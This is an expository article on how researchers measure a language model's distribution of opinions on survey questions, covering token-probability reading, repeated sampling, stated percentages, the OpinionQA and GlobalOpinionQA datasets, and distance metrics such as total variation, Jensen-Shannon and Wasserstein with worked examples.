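# Measuring a language model's distribution of opinions by token probabilities, repeated sampling and verbalized percentages

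## What it means for a model to have a distribution of opinions

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Some researchers give these models opinion surveys to find out whose views their answers resemble. Others want to use the models in place of human respondents, for instance to pilot a questionnaire. Both groups need to compare the model with people, and because people disagree, a single answer from the model is of little use. They need an *opinion distribution* for both the model and the group of people, which is the share of answers that falls on each option of a question.

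The table gives invented percentages for the question "How much should the government do to reduce differences in income?", which has four ordered options. It compares a surveyed public's answers with two different readings of one model.

| Option | People surveyed | Model: token probabilities | Model: stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A great deal | 40 | 94 | 35 |
| B. A fair amount | 30 | 4 | 30 |
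| C. Not much | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| D. Nothing at all | 10 | 1 | 15 |

The token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D when given only the question. By this measure, the model has a single, nearly fixed opinion. The stated percentages are what the same model writes when asked how the public would answer, and they suggest that it has a fair amount of information about how public opinion divides.

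Both readings are computed correctly, but it is not obvious that either should be called the model's opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use the term "model opinions" only for brevity in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They hold that a model has no opinions of its own and reflects those of the people who took part in making it. This limited sense of "opinion" is enough for measurement, but it means that some procedure always produces a model's opinion distribution, and a different procedure may produce a different distribution.

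### From a prompt to probabilities

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A standard function then turns the scores into next-token probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

To write a reply, the software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the prompt lists four lettered options and ends where the model must give a letter. The probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescaled to sum to one, look like a survey result before the model has written anything. These rescaled probabilities are the token-probability distribution, which is 94%, 4%, 1% and 1% in the example.

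The $T$ in the formula is the *temperature*, a setting that the model's user often controls. At $T = 1$ the software draws from the probabilities as the model computed them. At $T = 2$ the distribution 94/4/1/1 flattens to about 71/15/7/7, and at $T = 0.5$ it sharpens until A has 99.8 percent. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the top answer, so every call would return A. Temperature cannot reorder the options or break a tie. C and D are equal at every setting, so no temperature will bring this model to the public's 20 and 10.

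How to interpret the letter probabilities depends on how the model was trained. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. If 40 percent of the writers in some setting would answer A, the correct prediction for A is 0.4, and training rewards the model for giving that probability. These writers are the people who produced the training text, who are not the same population as a country's adults. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to follow requests and give preferred answers. This further training does not reward a spread of answers in itself, so if the people who rate answers mostly prefer A, the model does best by nearly always giving A.

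*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) describes text prediction as giving the model a statistical prior over human opinions, which *post-training* (all the training that comes afterwards) then shifts towards the opinions in the preference data. The 94 in the example could therefore reflect an imbalance in internet text, a strong preference among raters, or both, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

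### The measuring procedure

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a general four-step version of the procedure that also fits most other work in the field.

1. Choose a question $q$ with a fixed set of answer options.
2. Where a particular group $g$ is of interest, add text to the prompt so that the model answers for that group. This is *steering*, and it is optional.
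3. Read a distribution $\hat{y}_{g,q}$ from the model by some stated method.
4. Compare it with the *reference distribution* $y_{g,q}$, the human answer shares, usually from a survey.

People answer survey questions in sequence, but a model usually gets each question alone. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rewrote questions that relied on an earlier one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

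The most common form of steering uses a *persona*, a short description of an imagined respondent or group. Santurkar and colleagues tried three versions. They gave the model a multiple-choice question about, say, party affiliation with the group's answer filled in, a free-text self-description, or an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat. For each question they kept whichever version came closest to the human answers. This makes the models look better than they would in a new survey, where nobody would know which version to keep. Even so, the models still matched some groups better than others.

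*Few-shot steering* adds real survey data to the prompt. Meister and colleagues gave each model the five most similar questions with the group's true answer shares on each, and this worked better than a persona alone for every model they tested except GPT-3.5. It is also a different task, because the model can extrapolate from the survey results it is given.

A researcher can also steer a model by changing the language of the prompt, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, questioned one model in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and its answers did not move towards those of speakers of those languages. Liu and colleagues used eight languages and found that switching to the local one improved the match in over 82 percent of 240 combinations of model, country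 and other steering. For China, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.812 with a plain prompt in English to 0.837 with one in Chinese, and to 0.877 when few-shot examples in Chinese were added. Any of three differences could explain the conflicting results. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, which may be better at this, used the survey's official translations instead of having the model translate the questions, and read stated percentages instead of token probabilities.

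Personas are popular, but it is not fully settled whether they steer a model's answers at all. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the entire demographic identity in a natural prompt moved a model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models each answered as 640 personas, and the resulting shares were 23 to 31 percentage points away from the real population's. GPT-6-sol, at 31 points, was no closer than the much older GPT-4.1-mini, at 30. The models answered at temperature 0, so each persona could return only its top answer, and all the variety had to come from differences between personas.

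Country labels did better in Liu and colleagues' study, where a persona raised GPT-5's match with China from 0.835 to 0.895. But in that study the model stated percentages for a whole country instead of choosing one option as one person.

There are three main methods for the reading step. The first takes the token probabilities. The second, *repeated sampling*, puts the same question to the model in many separate calls and counts the answers. The third has the model write percentages as text, which gives a *verbalized distribution* (35/30/20/15 in the example). Meister and colleagues also tested a *one-call sequence*, in which the model writes 30 simulated answers in a single reply.

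The reference distribution needs some computing too. Where a survey supplies weights to correct for the people it failed to reach, the human distribution is

$$D_H(q) = \sum_{h \in H} w_h\, F(h,q)$$

where $F(h,q)$ marks the option that respondent $h$ chose and the weights $w_h$ sum to one. Refusals need a decision as well, because "Refused" has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "nothing at all". Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the distribution and compared the refusal rates of people and models separately. The comparison then reduces the two distributions to one number for how far apart they lie, and the choice of that number can change the verdict.

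### Three things a prompt can ask for

The procedure leaves open what the model has been asked to do. There are three possibilities, and the wording of many prompts blurs them.

A prompt can ask for the model's own answer. The default prompt of Durmus and colleagues gives the question and the options, then starts the model's reply with something like "If I had to choose, my answer would be (", so the next token is almost certain to be a letter. A survey can't show that 94/4/1/1 is wrong for this request, only that the model is more one-sided than the public, which may or may not be a fault. Santurkar and colleagues make a similar point when they call their dataset a probe and warn developers against optimizing for it indiscriminately.

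A prompt can instead ask the model to answer as a member of a group. Each reply then represents one imagined respondent, and if replies were drawn in proportion to the public's views, about 40 in 100 would be A. But the usual prompts do not quite specify this. Durmus and colleagues asked how "someone from Russia" would answer whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model chose "morally unacceptable" and explained that most Russians would see it that way. In another response, it described what it expected from "a typical Russian". A model that interprets "someone" as the typical person should answer A every time in the income example. A hundred of its answers would then give 100/0/0/0, even though it had correctly identified the most common view.

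The prompt can instead ask for an estimate of how a population answers. This is a factual question whose answer, 40/30/20/10, can be checked and fits in a single reply. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares this request with the previous one. For each of 100 survey questions, the model answers under 100 separate personas and also estimates the population's distribution once, without a persona. The title of *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) makes the same distinction between pooling many individual answers (emulating) and stating the resulting distribution directly (estimating).

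Some prompts mix simulating an answer with describing a distribution of answers. The prompt in *Speak vs. Know* (2026) tells the model that its task is to simulate an answer from the members of a group, and a few lines later to express the distribution of the group's answers.

Researchers can choose the request and the reading method separately. They can take token probabilities after a bare question or after a persona, and they can ask for percentages about the public or about the model's own leanings. The two model columns in the income example differ in both request and method. The 94/4/1/1 column comes from asking for the model's own view and reading token probabilities, while the 35/30/20/15 column comes from asking for an estimate in written percentages. Part of the gap between them may therefore reflect the different requests rather than an inconsistency in the model.

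### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Most of the survey evidence on these questions comes from two datasets from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, and Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA with a similar design.

| | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Survey source | 15 polls of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, 2017–2021 | Pew's Global Attitudes surveys; World Values Survey, wave 7 |
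| Questions | 1,498 | 2,556 (2,203 from Pew, 353 from the World Values Survey) |
| Human groups | US public and 60 demographic groups within it | Countries |
| Original reading method | Token probabilities of the option letters | Token probabilities of the option letters |

OpinionQA covers 23 broad topics, from guns to personal finance. Its 60 groups are defined by twelve traits such as age, income, religion and party. Because Pew publishes individual responses, a researcher can also see how traits combine in real people and build personas in the same proportions. GlobalOpinionQA reduces each country's answers to one set of shares per question. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that this hides disagreement within a country, though the shares still show what proportion of respondents chose each option.

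The first results come from models that are no longer current. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, both base and tuned. The opinions of each of the 60 groups were closer to those of the US public as a whole than any model's were. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, tuned with human feedback, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option.

In the study's group scores, the tuned model text-davinci-003 matched both liberals and the very conservative less closely than the older base model davinci did, but the drop was smaller for liberals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with the very conservative, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661. These scores qualify the finding the study is often remembered for, that such tuning moved models towards liberal opinion. The difference between the two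 models is also not purely an effect of tuning, because OpenAI did not make text-davinci-003 from davinci. *Emulate or Estimate?* avoids that problem by testing each tuned model against its own base.

Durmus and colleagues tested a single Anthropic model. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.08 percent of Russians chose it. Naming a country in the prompt changed the model's answers a lot, sometimes too much. On sex between unmarried adults, the probability of "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8 percent to 73.9 percent when the prompt named Russia, where about 31 percent of people give that answer.

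Both datasets share the limits of surveys, which are sensitive to wording and to what respondents think is proper to say. Anthropic also notes on its dataset's page that the surveys were not designed for language models, so they may have limited validity as a test of one. Survey answers also become outdated. OpinionQA's newest are from July 2021, so a 2026 model that departs from them may differ from today's public or only from the public of five years ago. Liu and colleagues compared models with three successive waves of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions common to all three, and found that the models matched the most recent wave most closely.

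Later studies seldom use either dataset in full. For their steering tests, Santurkar and colleagues picked 500 OpinionQA questions on which groups often disagree, and Meister and colleagues drew 100 at random from those 500. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* also uses 100, all with five-point scales. Two scores "on OpinionQA" may therefore be based on mostly different questions, and a model that puts all its probability on one answer will do worse on questions chosen for disagreement.

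## How the distance between model and human answers is computed

Most studies of opinion distributions use one of four formulas to compare the human shares with the model's. Below, $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's share for that option. In the income example, $p$ is 40/30/20/10, while $q$ is 94/4/1/1 for the token probabilities and 35/30/20/15 for the stated percentages.

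### Total variation distance

The simplest of the four is the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of shares:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

The token probabilities differ from the public's shares by 54, 26, 19 and 9 points. These differences add up to 108 points, and half of that is 54 points, or a TV of 0.54. The formula halves the sum because each extra point on one option is missing from another, so the sum counts it twice. The stated percentages differ from the public's shares by 5 points on A and 5 on D, so their TV is 0.05.

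Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, interpret total variation distance (TV) as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. For the token probabilities, this share is 54 in every 100. Meister and colleagues also use TV, averaging it over questions and then over groups. TV doesn't depend on the order of the answer options, so it works for any set of them, including a list of political parties.

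### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory and compares shares by their ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Using base-2 logarithms, the divergence from the public's shares is 1.58 bits to the token probabilities and 0.02 bits to the stated percentages. The order of the two distributions matters, as the divergence from the token probabilities to the public's shares is 0.97 bits. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that swapping model and human in this way could change the conclusion about how representative a model is.

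A more serious problem arises when the model gives no probability to an option that some people chose. Suppose the model never chooses D, which 10 percent of people chose. The term for D is then $0.1 \times \log(0.1/0)$, which is infinite, so the whole sum is infinite however well the model does on the other options. One such question makes the average over the whole survey infinite. When answers are counted, this can easily happen by chance. In 30 draws from the public's own shares, D fails to appear about 4 percent of the time, so even a perfect sampler would sometimes get an infinite score. A researcher can avoid this by giving every option a small minimum share, but the score then depends on the minimum chosen. D's term is 0.33 bits if the minimum is 1 percent and 1.00 bits if it is 0.01 percent.

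The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence solves both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $m=\frac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\frac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

JS stays the same when $p$ and $q$ are swapped, and it is always finite because $m_i$ is above zero wherever either distribution is. In the example, JS is 0.27 bits for the token probabilities and 0.005 bits for the stated percentages.

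JS values from different papers are hard to compare because authors use different logarithms and many take the square root of the divergence, called the JS *distance*. Durmus and colleagues used this distance for GlobalOpinionQA, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) follows them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which compares repeated runs of a model with each other, uses three versions. Some of its tables give divergences in natural logarithms (at most 0.69), one gives them in base 2 (at most 1), and others give distances (at most 0.83). For the token probabilities in the income example, these versions would be 0.19, 0.27 and 0.43, and the distance in base 2 would be 0.52. The abbreviation "JSD" means the distance in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) but the divergence in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating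 LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026).

### Wasserstein distance on ordered options

Neither TV nor JS uses the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues object to this for survey questions. If everyone answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would have the same TV as one that always answered "not at all", although "a fair amount" is clearly nearer to "a great deal". They instead use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Moving a share of 0.1 by two options adds 0.2 to the distance.

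For ordered options one step apart, there is a short way to compute it. Add up each distribution's shares from the first option onwards to get the running totals $P_k$ and $Q_k$, then sum the gaps between them:

$$W(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}|P_k-Q_k|$$

The running totals are 40, 70 and 90 percent for the public and 94, 98 and 99 percent for the token probabilities. The gaps of 54, 28 and 9 add up to 91 points, so $W = 0.91$, and the average respondent would have to move by almost one option to match the token probabilities. The running totals of the stated percentages differ from the public's by 5 points each, so $W = 0.15$.

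The largest possible value is $N-1$, when all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. Santurkar and colleagues divide by this maximum, subtract from 1 and average over questions to get their alignment score:

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions. For the token probabilities, the normalized distance is $0.91/3$, or about 0.30, so the score is 0.70. The stated percentages score 0.95. *Speak vs. Know* uses the same score for the World Values Survey. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance on ten-point scales for the same reason as Santurkar and colleagues.

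This method assumes that the options are equally spaced, so the step from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as much as the step from "not much" to "nothing at all". Nobody has measured whether these steps are equal. Some options don't belong on the scale. When the last option is a hedge such as "Neither" or "About the same", Santurkar and colleagues place it at the average position of the others.

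### When the metrics disagree

Suppose one model matches the public except that 20 points move from A to B, giving 20/50/20/10. In a second model, 20 points move from A to D, giving 20/30/20/30. Both have a TV of 0.20, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 for the first model, where the answers move to the neighbouring option, and 0.6 for the second, where they move to the far end of the scale. JS also differs, at 0.043 and 0.062 bits, but only because D starts with a smaller share than B. Reordering the options would not change either JS value.

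The choice of distance can also reverse the ranking of two models, because Wasserstein distance favours models that stay near the middle of the scale. A model that always answers B is wrong about the most popular answer, and its TV of 0.70 is worse than the token probabilities' 0.54. But its normalized Wasserstein distance of 0.27 is better than their 0.30, because B is in the middle and nobody's answer is more than two steps away.

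TV and Wasserstein distance also gave different rankings on real data in *Emulate or Estimate?*, which tested the base model Qwen3-14B in two ways. TV was lower when the model estimated the population's shares directly (0.236) than when researchers pooled individual simulated answers (0.263). Wasserstein distance, which runs from 0 to 3 for the study's four-option questions, was lower for pooling (0.457) than for direct estimation (0.492).

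Scores that use different measures are also on different scales. The normalized Wasserstein distance can never exceed TV, because no share can move further than the full length of the scale. A score of 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance therefore always shows at least as much agreement as 1 minus TV. In the example, the two scores for the token probabilities are 0.70 and 0.46. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* found consistently higher agreement between models and human experts with a JS score, $1-\mathrm{JS}$, than with a chi-square score, $1/(1+\chi^2)$. Chi-square divides each squared gap by a share, so it heavily penalizes errors on rare options. For the token probabilities in the income example, these two scores are 0.73 and 0.45 when chi-square divides by the human shares.

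A sensible rule is to choose the measure by the type of question. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered options and TV for unordered ones, and notes that TV is a Wasserstein distance in which any two different options are a distance of 1 apart. *Reward Model Perspectives* divides questions the same way but uses JS distance in place of TV. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* averages Wasserstein and JS distance with equal weight. The average reflects both kinds of error but no longer has a simple meaning, such as the share of people who would have to change their answers.

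### What a single distance leaves out

A distance measures how far a model's answers are from the public's but not what kind of mistake the model makes. If the public splits 40/30/20/10, model distributions of 60/25/10/5 and 25/25/25/25 both have a TV of 0.20, although the first makes opinion look more settled than it is and the second shows no leaning.

*Entropy* tells them apart by measuring how spread out a distribution is. Its normalized form is

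$$H(p)=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

which is 0 when one option has everything and 1 when all options are equal. The public in the example has an entropy of 0.92, the 60/25/10/5 distribution 0.75 and the equal shares 1. The token probabilities have 0.20 and the stated percentages 0.96, so the stated percentages are slightly too flat. Real data show the same pattern. In *Speak vs. Know*, average human entropy on the World Values Survey was 0.766, while three models' token probabilities had averages between 0.17 and 0.51 and their stated percentages between 0.83 and 0.87.

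Entropy estimated from few answers is too low on average, because rare options are often missing. The Miller-Madow correction adds $(N-1)/2n$ to the entropy before normalization, in natural logarithms, where $n$ is the number of answers. With four options and 30 answers, this is 0.05, or about 0.04 on the normalized scale. Rennard and Xypolopoulos apply it to their human groups, some of which have only 20 respondents. They still found the models' distributions more spread out than the human ones, but removing refusals, which the models predicted too often, eliminated about half of the difference.

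For some purposes only the most popular answer matters. *Top-answer agreement* is the share of questions on which the model's top answer is also the public's. *Soft accuracy* gives partial credit for a near miss on an ordered scale:

$$1-\frac{|i_{\text{model}}-i_{\text{human}}|}{N-1}$$

where $i$ is the position of each top answer. If the public's top answer is A, a model whose top answer is A scores 1, one with B scores 0.67 and one with D scores 0. Both readings in the income example score 1, even though their TVs are 0.54 and 0.05.

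Comparing the alignment score with soft accuracy helps to locate the error. With personas in *Speak vs. Know*, the stated percentages had the better alignment score for all three models, but soft accuracy was about equal, with token probabilities slightly ahead for Llama-3.1-70B (0.813 against 0.791). The two methods were therefore about equally good at identifying the most popular answer and differed mainly in how they distributed the remaining probability. Top-answer measures are less useful when opinion is evenly divided, because a one-point lead in the survey decides which answer counts as correct.

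When the options have numerical positions, comparing means and standard deviations is another way to separate the errors. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) divides the gap between human and simulated decisions into a difference in the average and a difference in the spread. With the income options numbered 1 to 4, the public's answers have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The distribution from the token probabilities has a mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.40, so it is both too close to A and too narrow. A change to the prompt might correct the mean without widening the distribution.

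### Baselines

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* argues that a distance such as a TV of 0.25 cannot be interpreted without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is the *uniform baseline*, which gives every option the same share and requires no knowledge of people. The *majority baseline* uses the survey results to put everything on the public's most popular answer. It shows how well a model would do if it always identified the top answer and ignored all disagreement.

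| Compared with the public (entropy 0.92) | TV | Normalized Wasserstein | JS, bits | KL from the public, bits | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.58 | 0.20 |
| Stated percentages | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Majority baseline | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 | infinite | 0 |

On every distance in the table, the token probabilities do worse than giving each option 25 percent. They do only a little better than the majority baseline, because they put nearly all the probability on the majority option and just a few percentage points on the others.

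Meister and colleagues report an average TV across their three datasets of 0.363 for the uniform baseline and 0.712 for the majority baseline (0.707 in their text). The uniform baseline does much better because people are divided on most of these questions. The majority baseline would do better on questions with near consensus. The baselines therefore have to be computed on the same questions as the model's score.

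Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, build the uniform baseline $U$ into the score itself:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(p,q)}{\mathrm{TV}(p,U)}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the income example, the stated percentages would score 75 and the token probabilities −170. Ten of the 45 models in the study averaged below 0. The formula divides by zero when people are evenly split, so Hu and colleagues replace the denominator with its average over the whole dataset.

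The alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues needs a baseline even more, because its scale is misleading. A uniform baseline, which gives every option an equal share, is never more than half the maximum Wasserstein distance from any distribution. It therefore always scores at least 0.5, and it scores 0.83 in the income example. A model can score 0.77 even if its answers contain no information about the public. The score also depends on the shape of the public's opinion, so a country with nearly even shares, such as Mongolia in *Speak vs. Know*, can rank close to the top for a model that spreads its answers almost evenly.

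Whether a model beats the uniform baseline can depend on the distance measure. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, pooled answers from base models beat the baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 of 21 on total variation (TV) distance. The models often put probability near the right options without getting the individual shares right.

Differences between groups of people provide another reference point. Santurkar and colleagues found that on most topics the models agreed with the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared how models and people label texts, and found that a group of models was nearly as close to the human annotators as the annotators were to each other. The total variation distance between the models and the annotators was 0.49.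 When the researchers divided the annotators and compared them with each other, the average was 0.45, and a randomized baseline had 0.75.

### Sampling error in the model's answers

A model that samples from exactly the right distribution will usually still not match it in a limited number of answers, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often don't give five heads. Any mismatch makes the total variation distance (TV) positive, so even this model's expected TV is above zero.

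Rennard and Xypolopoulos give a formula for its size. With $n$ draws, the observed share of option $i$ differs from $p_i$ by an error that is roughly normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/n}$. The average size of a normal error, ignoring its sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Adding these up over the options and halving gives

$$E[\mathrm{TV}]\approx\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

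In the income example, the sum on the right is 1.65 for the public's shares, so the expected TV is about 0.12 at 30 draws, 0.07 at 100 and 0.03 at 500. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked the formula by simulation and found that it was at most 4 percent too high with 20 or more draws.

With only 10 draws, the exact expected TV of a perfect sampler in the example is about 0.20, the same as that of the uniform baseline, so TV can't distinguish the two on average. In one test, Rennard and Xypolopoulos had about ten simulated answers per group and question, and they advise against using those results to judge accuracy.

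Meister and colleagues estimated the same effect for their one-call sequences of 30 answers. They drew 30 answers from the true human distributions and found an average TV of 0.115, which they call the *discretization error*. They list it beside the models' scores without subtracting it. Stated percentages have no such error, so comparing the two methods somewhat favors stated percentages. But a one-call sequence can score below 0.115, because a model that writes all 30 answers in one reply can keep count, which it can't do across separate calls. A list with 12 As, 9 Bs, 6 Cs and 3 Ds, for instance, would match the example exactly.

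The error is also larger when a question has more options or opinion is more evenly divided, and it is zero when everybody agrees. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) therefore argue in *Sample What You Say* that raw TV values are not comparable across target distributions. They report *excess TV*, the measured TV minus the expected TV of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. They usually take 500 draws and find the perfect sampler's value by simulation. If 30 answers to the income question had a TV of 0.20, the excess would be about 0.08.

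Excess TV correctly averages zero for a model that matches the human distribution, but it is too low for models with large errors. If a researcher draws 30 answers from the model whose token probabilities are 94/4/1/1, its measured TV will be about 0.54 on average, the same as its true TV. This is because A is too common and the other options too rare in nearly every sample, so the random differences between samples cancel out. Excess TV still subtracts 0.12, which leaves 0.42. Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge that their own version of the measure overcorrects in this way, making the models look better than they are.

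Squared distance avoids the problem. Writing $\hat q$ for the observed shares, its expected value splits exactly into the true distance and the sampling error:

$$E\left[\sum_i(\hat q_i-p_i)^2\right]=\sum_i(q_i-p_i)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$$

A researcher can estimate the last term from the data and remove it. The drawback is that a squared distance no longer corresponds to a share of respondents.

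Stated percentages can vary from one call to the next, so a single stated distribution is also a sample, even though it isn't calculated by counting answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among the options. For GPT-4o-mini, repeated runs of the same questions differed by an average TV distance of about 0.12.

### Sampling error in the survey, and averages over questions

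The reference distribution also has sampling error, which matters little for a national sample of several thousand people but much more for small groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that one wave of a large US survey panel contains only about 30 Black Republicans. If their true shares on some question were 40/30/20/10, the survey's estimate would have an expected TV of 0.12 from those shares. A perfect model that also answered 30 times would be about 0.17 from the survey, because the two errors combine.

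To measure this directly, Rennard and Xypolopoulos randomly split the respondents in each group into two halves and compared the halves. The average TV between halves was 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, 0.120 for two traits and 0.147 for three. These figures overstate the error for the full group by a factor of two, because each half has half the respondents and both sides of the comparison are uncertain. A perfect simulator compared with the full groups would therefore have a TV of roughly 0.04 to 0.07. Survey weights add to the uncertainty, since a few respondents with large weights can dominate a small group. The effective number of respondents, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, was a little over half the actual number in these data.

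Ignoring sampling error can produce false findings. Rennard and Xypolopoulos first found that models were worst at simulating people with unusual combinations of traits, such as Republican atheists, for whom the total variation distance was 0.277. But such groups are small, and sampling error accounted for 0.099 of that distance. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups, and there was no longer any sign that models were worse at simulating unusual combinations.

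Averaging over many questions makes the result more stable but doesn't remove the problem, because sampling error still adds to each question's TV. For example, Meister and colleagues' discretization error averages 0.115 instead of zero, with a confidence interval of only 0.004 on either side. The average can also hide instability in individual results. In the repeated runs of Rennard and Xypolopoulos, the overall error changed by less than 0.001 from run to run, while the answers to individual questions changed by about 0.12.

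The result also depends on whether a study averages the answer shares before computing the distance or averages the distances afterward. If a model overestimates the share choosing A by 20 percentage points on one question and underestimates it by 20 on the next, averaging the shares first cancels the errors. The studies described here avoid this by computing a distance for each question and then taking the mean. A mean TV of 0.30 may still come from a model that is moderately wrong on every question or from one that is nearly perfect on half the questions and very wrong on the others.

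The confidence interval around such a mean depends on what the researchers treat as independent. *Emulate or Estimate?* resamples individual questions. But questions from the same survey wave share respondents, so an unusual sample affects all of them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos resample whole waves for this reason.

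## Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens

Reading token probabilities takes one run of the model, so the result has none of the sampling error of an estimate from 30 or 100 separate answers. Santurkar and colleagues used this method for OpinionQA in 2023, and many later studies copied it. It works well for base models, but with instruction-tuned models it often gives a distribution that matches neither the public's opinions nor the model's own written answers.

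### The procedure

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the usual version of this method, which has five steps for the income question.

1. Label the four options A to D.
2. Write a prompt with the question and the labelled options that stops where the answer should begin, usually after "Answer:".
3. Run the model once and record the next-token probabilities of A, B, C and D.
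4. Discard the probabilities of all other tokens.
5. Divide each of the four probabilities by their sum.

If $c$ is the prompt and $t_i$ is the label of option $i$, the model's share for that option is

$$q_i=\frac{p(t_i\mid c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}p(t_j\mid c)}$$

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the sum in the denominator the *option mass*. The percentages you get after dividing by it don't show how large it was. If the model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.47, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.005, the option mass is 0.5 and the result is 94%, 4%, 1% and 1%. If all four probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the result would be the same, although the model would almost never begin a reply with any of these letters.

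The way a prompt ends can keep the total probability of the answer options high. Hu and colleagues, who used token probabilities only for base models, ended their prompt with an opening bracket so that a letter was the natural next token. Even a base model with half a billion parameters put 0.98 of its probability on the options.

Guo and colleagues show that the method can fail badly when the option mass is low. They gave the model a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. Qwen3-4B began by answering the quoted question instead. Its most probable next token was a letter in 118 of 120 prompts, and the median option mass of the five numbers was about $10^{-15}$. Across three Qwen3 models, the rescaled forecasts looked normal but predicted the reader's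 success no better than chance.

The remedy was to start the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". This raised the median option mass from below one half to above it in all nine models tested, and the Qwen3 forecasts became somewhat better than chance. Guo and colleagues did not test opinion questions, but a prompt that quotes a survey question and then asks how many people would choose an answer has the same structure as their prompts.

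A low option mass is a reason for caution, but the reading can still be informative. In another of their tests, the median combined probability of the tokens "True" and "False" was less than one in ten million. After rescaling, the two probabilities still separated the model's correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

### From options to tokens

The procedure assumes that each label corresponds to one token, but a label can correspond to several. Llama 3.1, for example, has one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space before it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two in 15 models on questions with correct answers. Reading the token with the space gave higher accuracy, by as much as 11 percent in one case, and changed which model ranked first. Santurkar and colleagues read the token without the space. These accuracy results don't establish how much the choice changes an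 opinion distribution, because the distribution depends on all the answer probabilities and accuracy depends only on the top answer.

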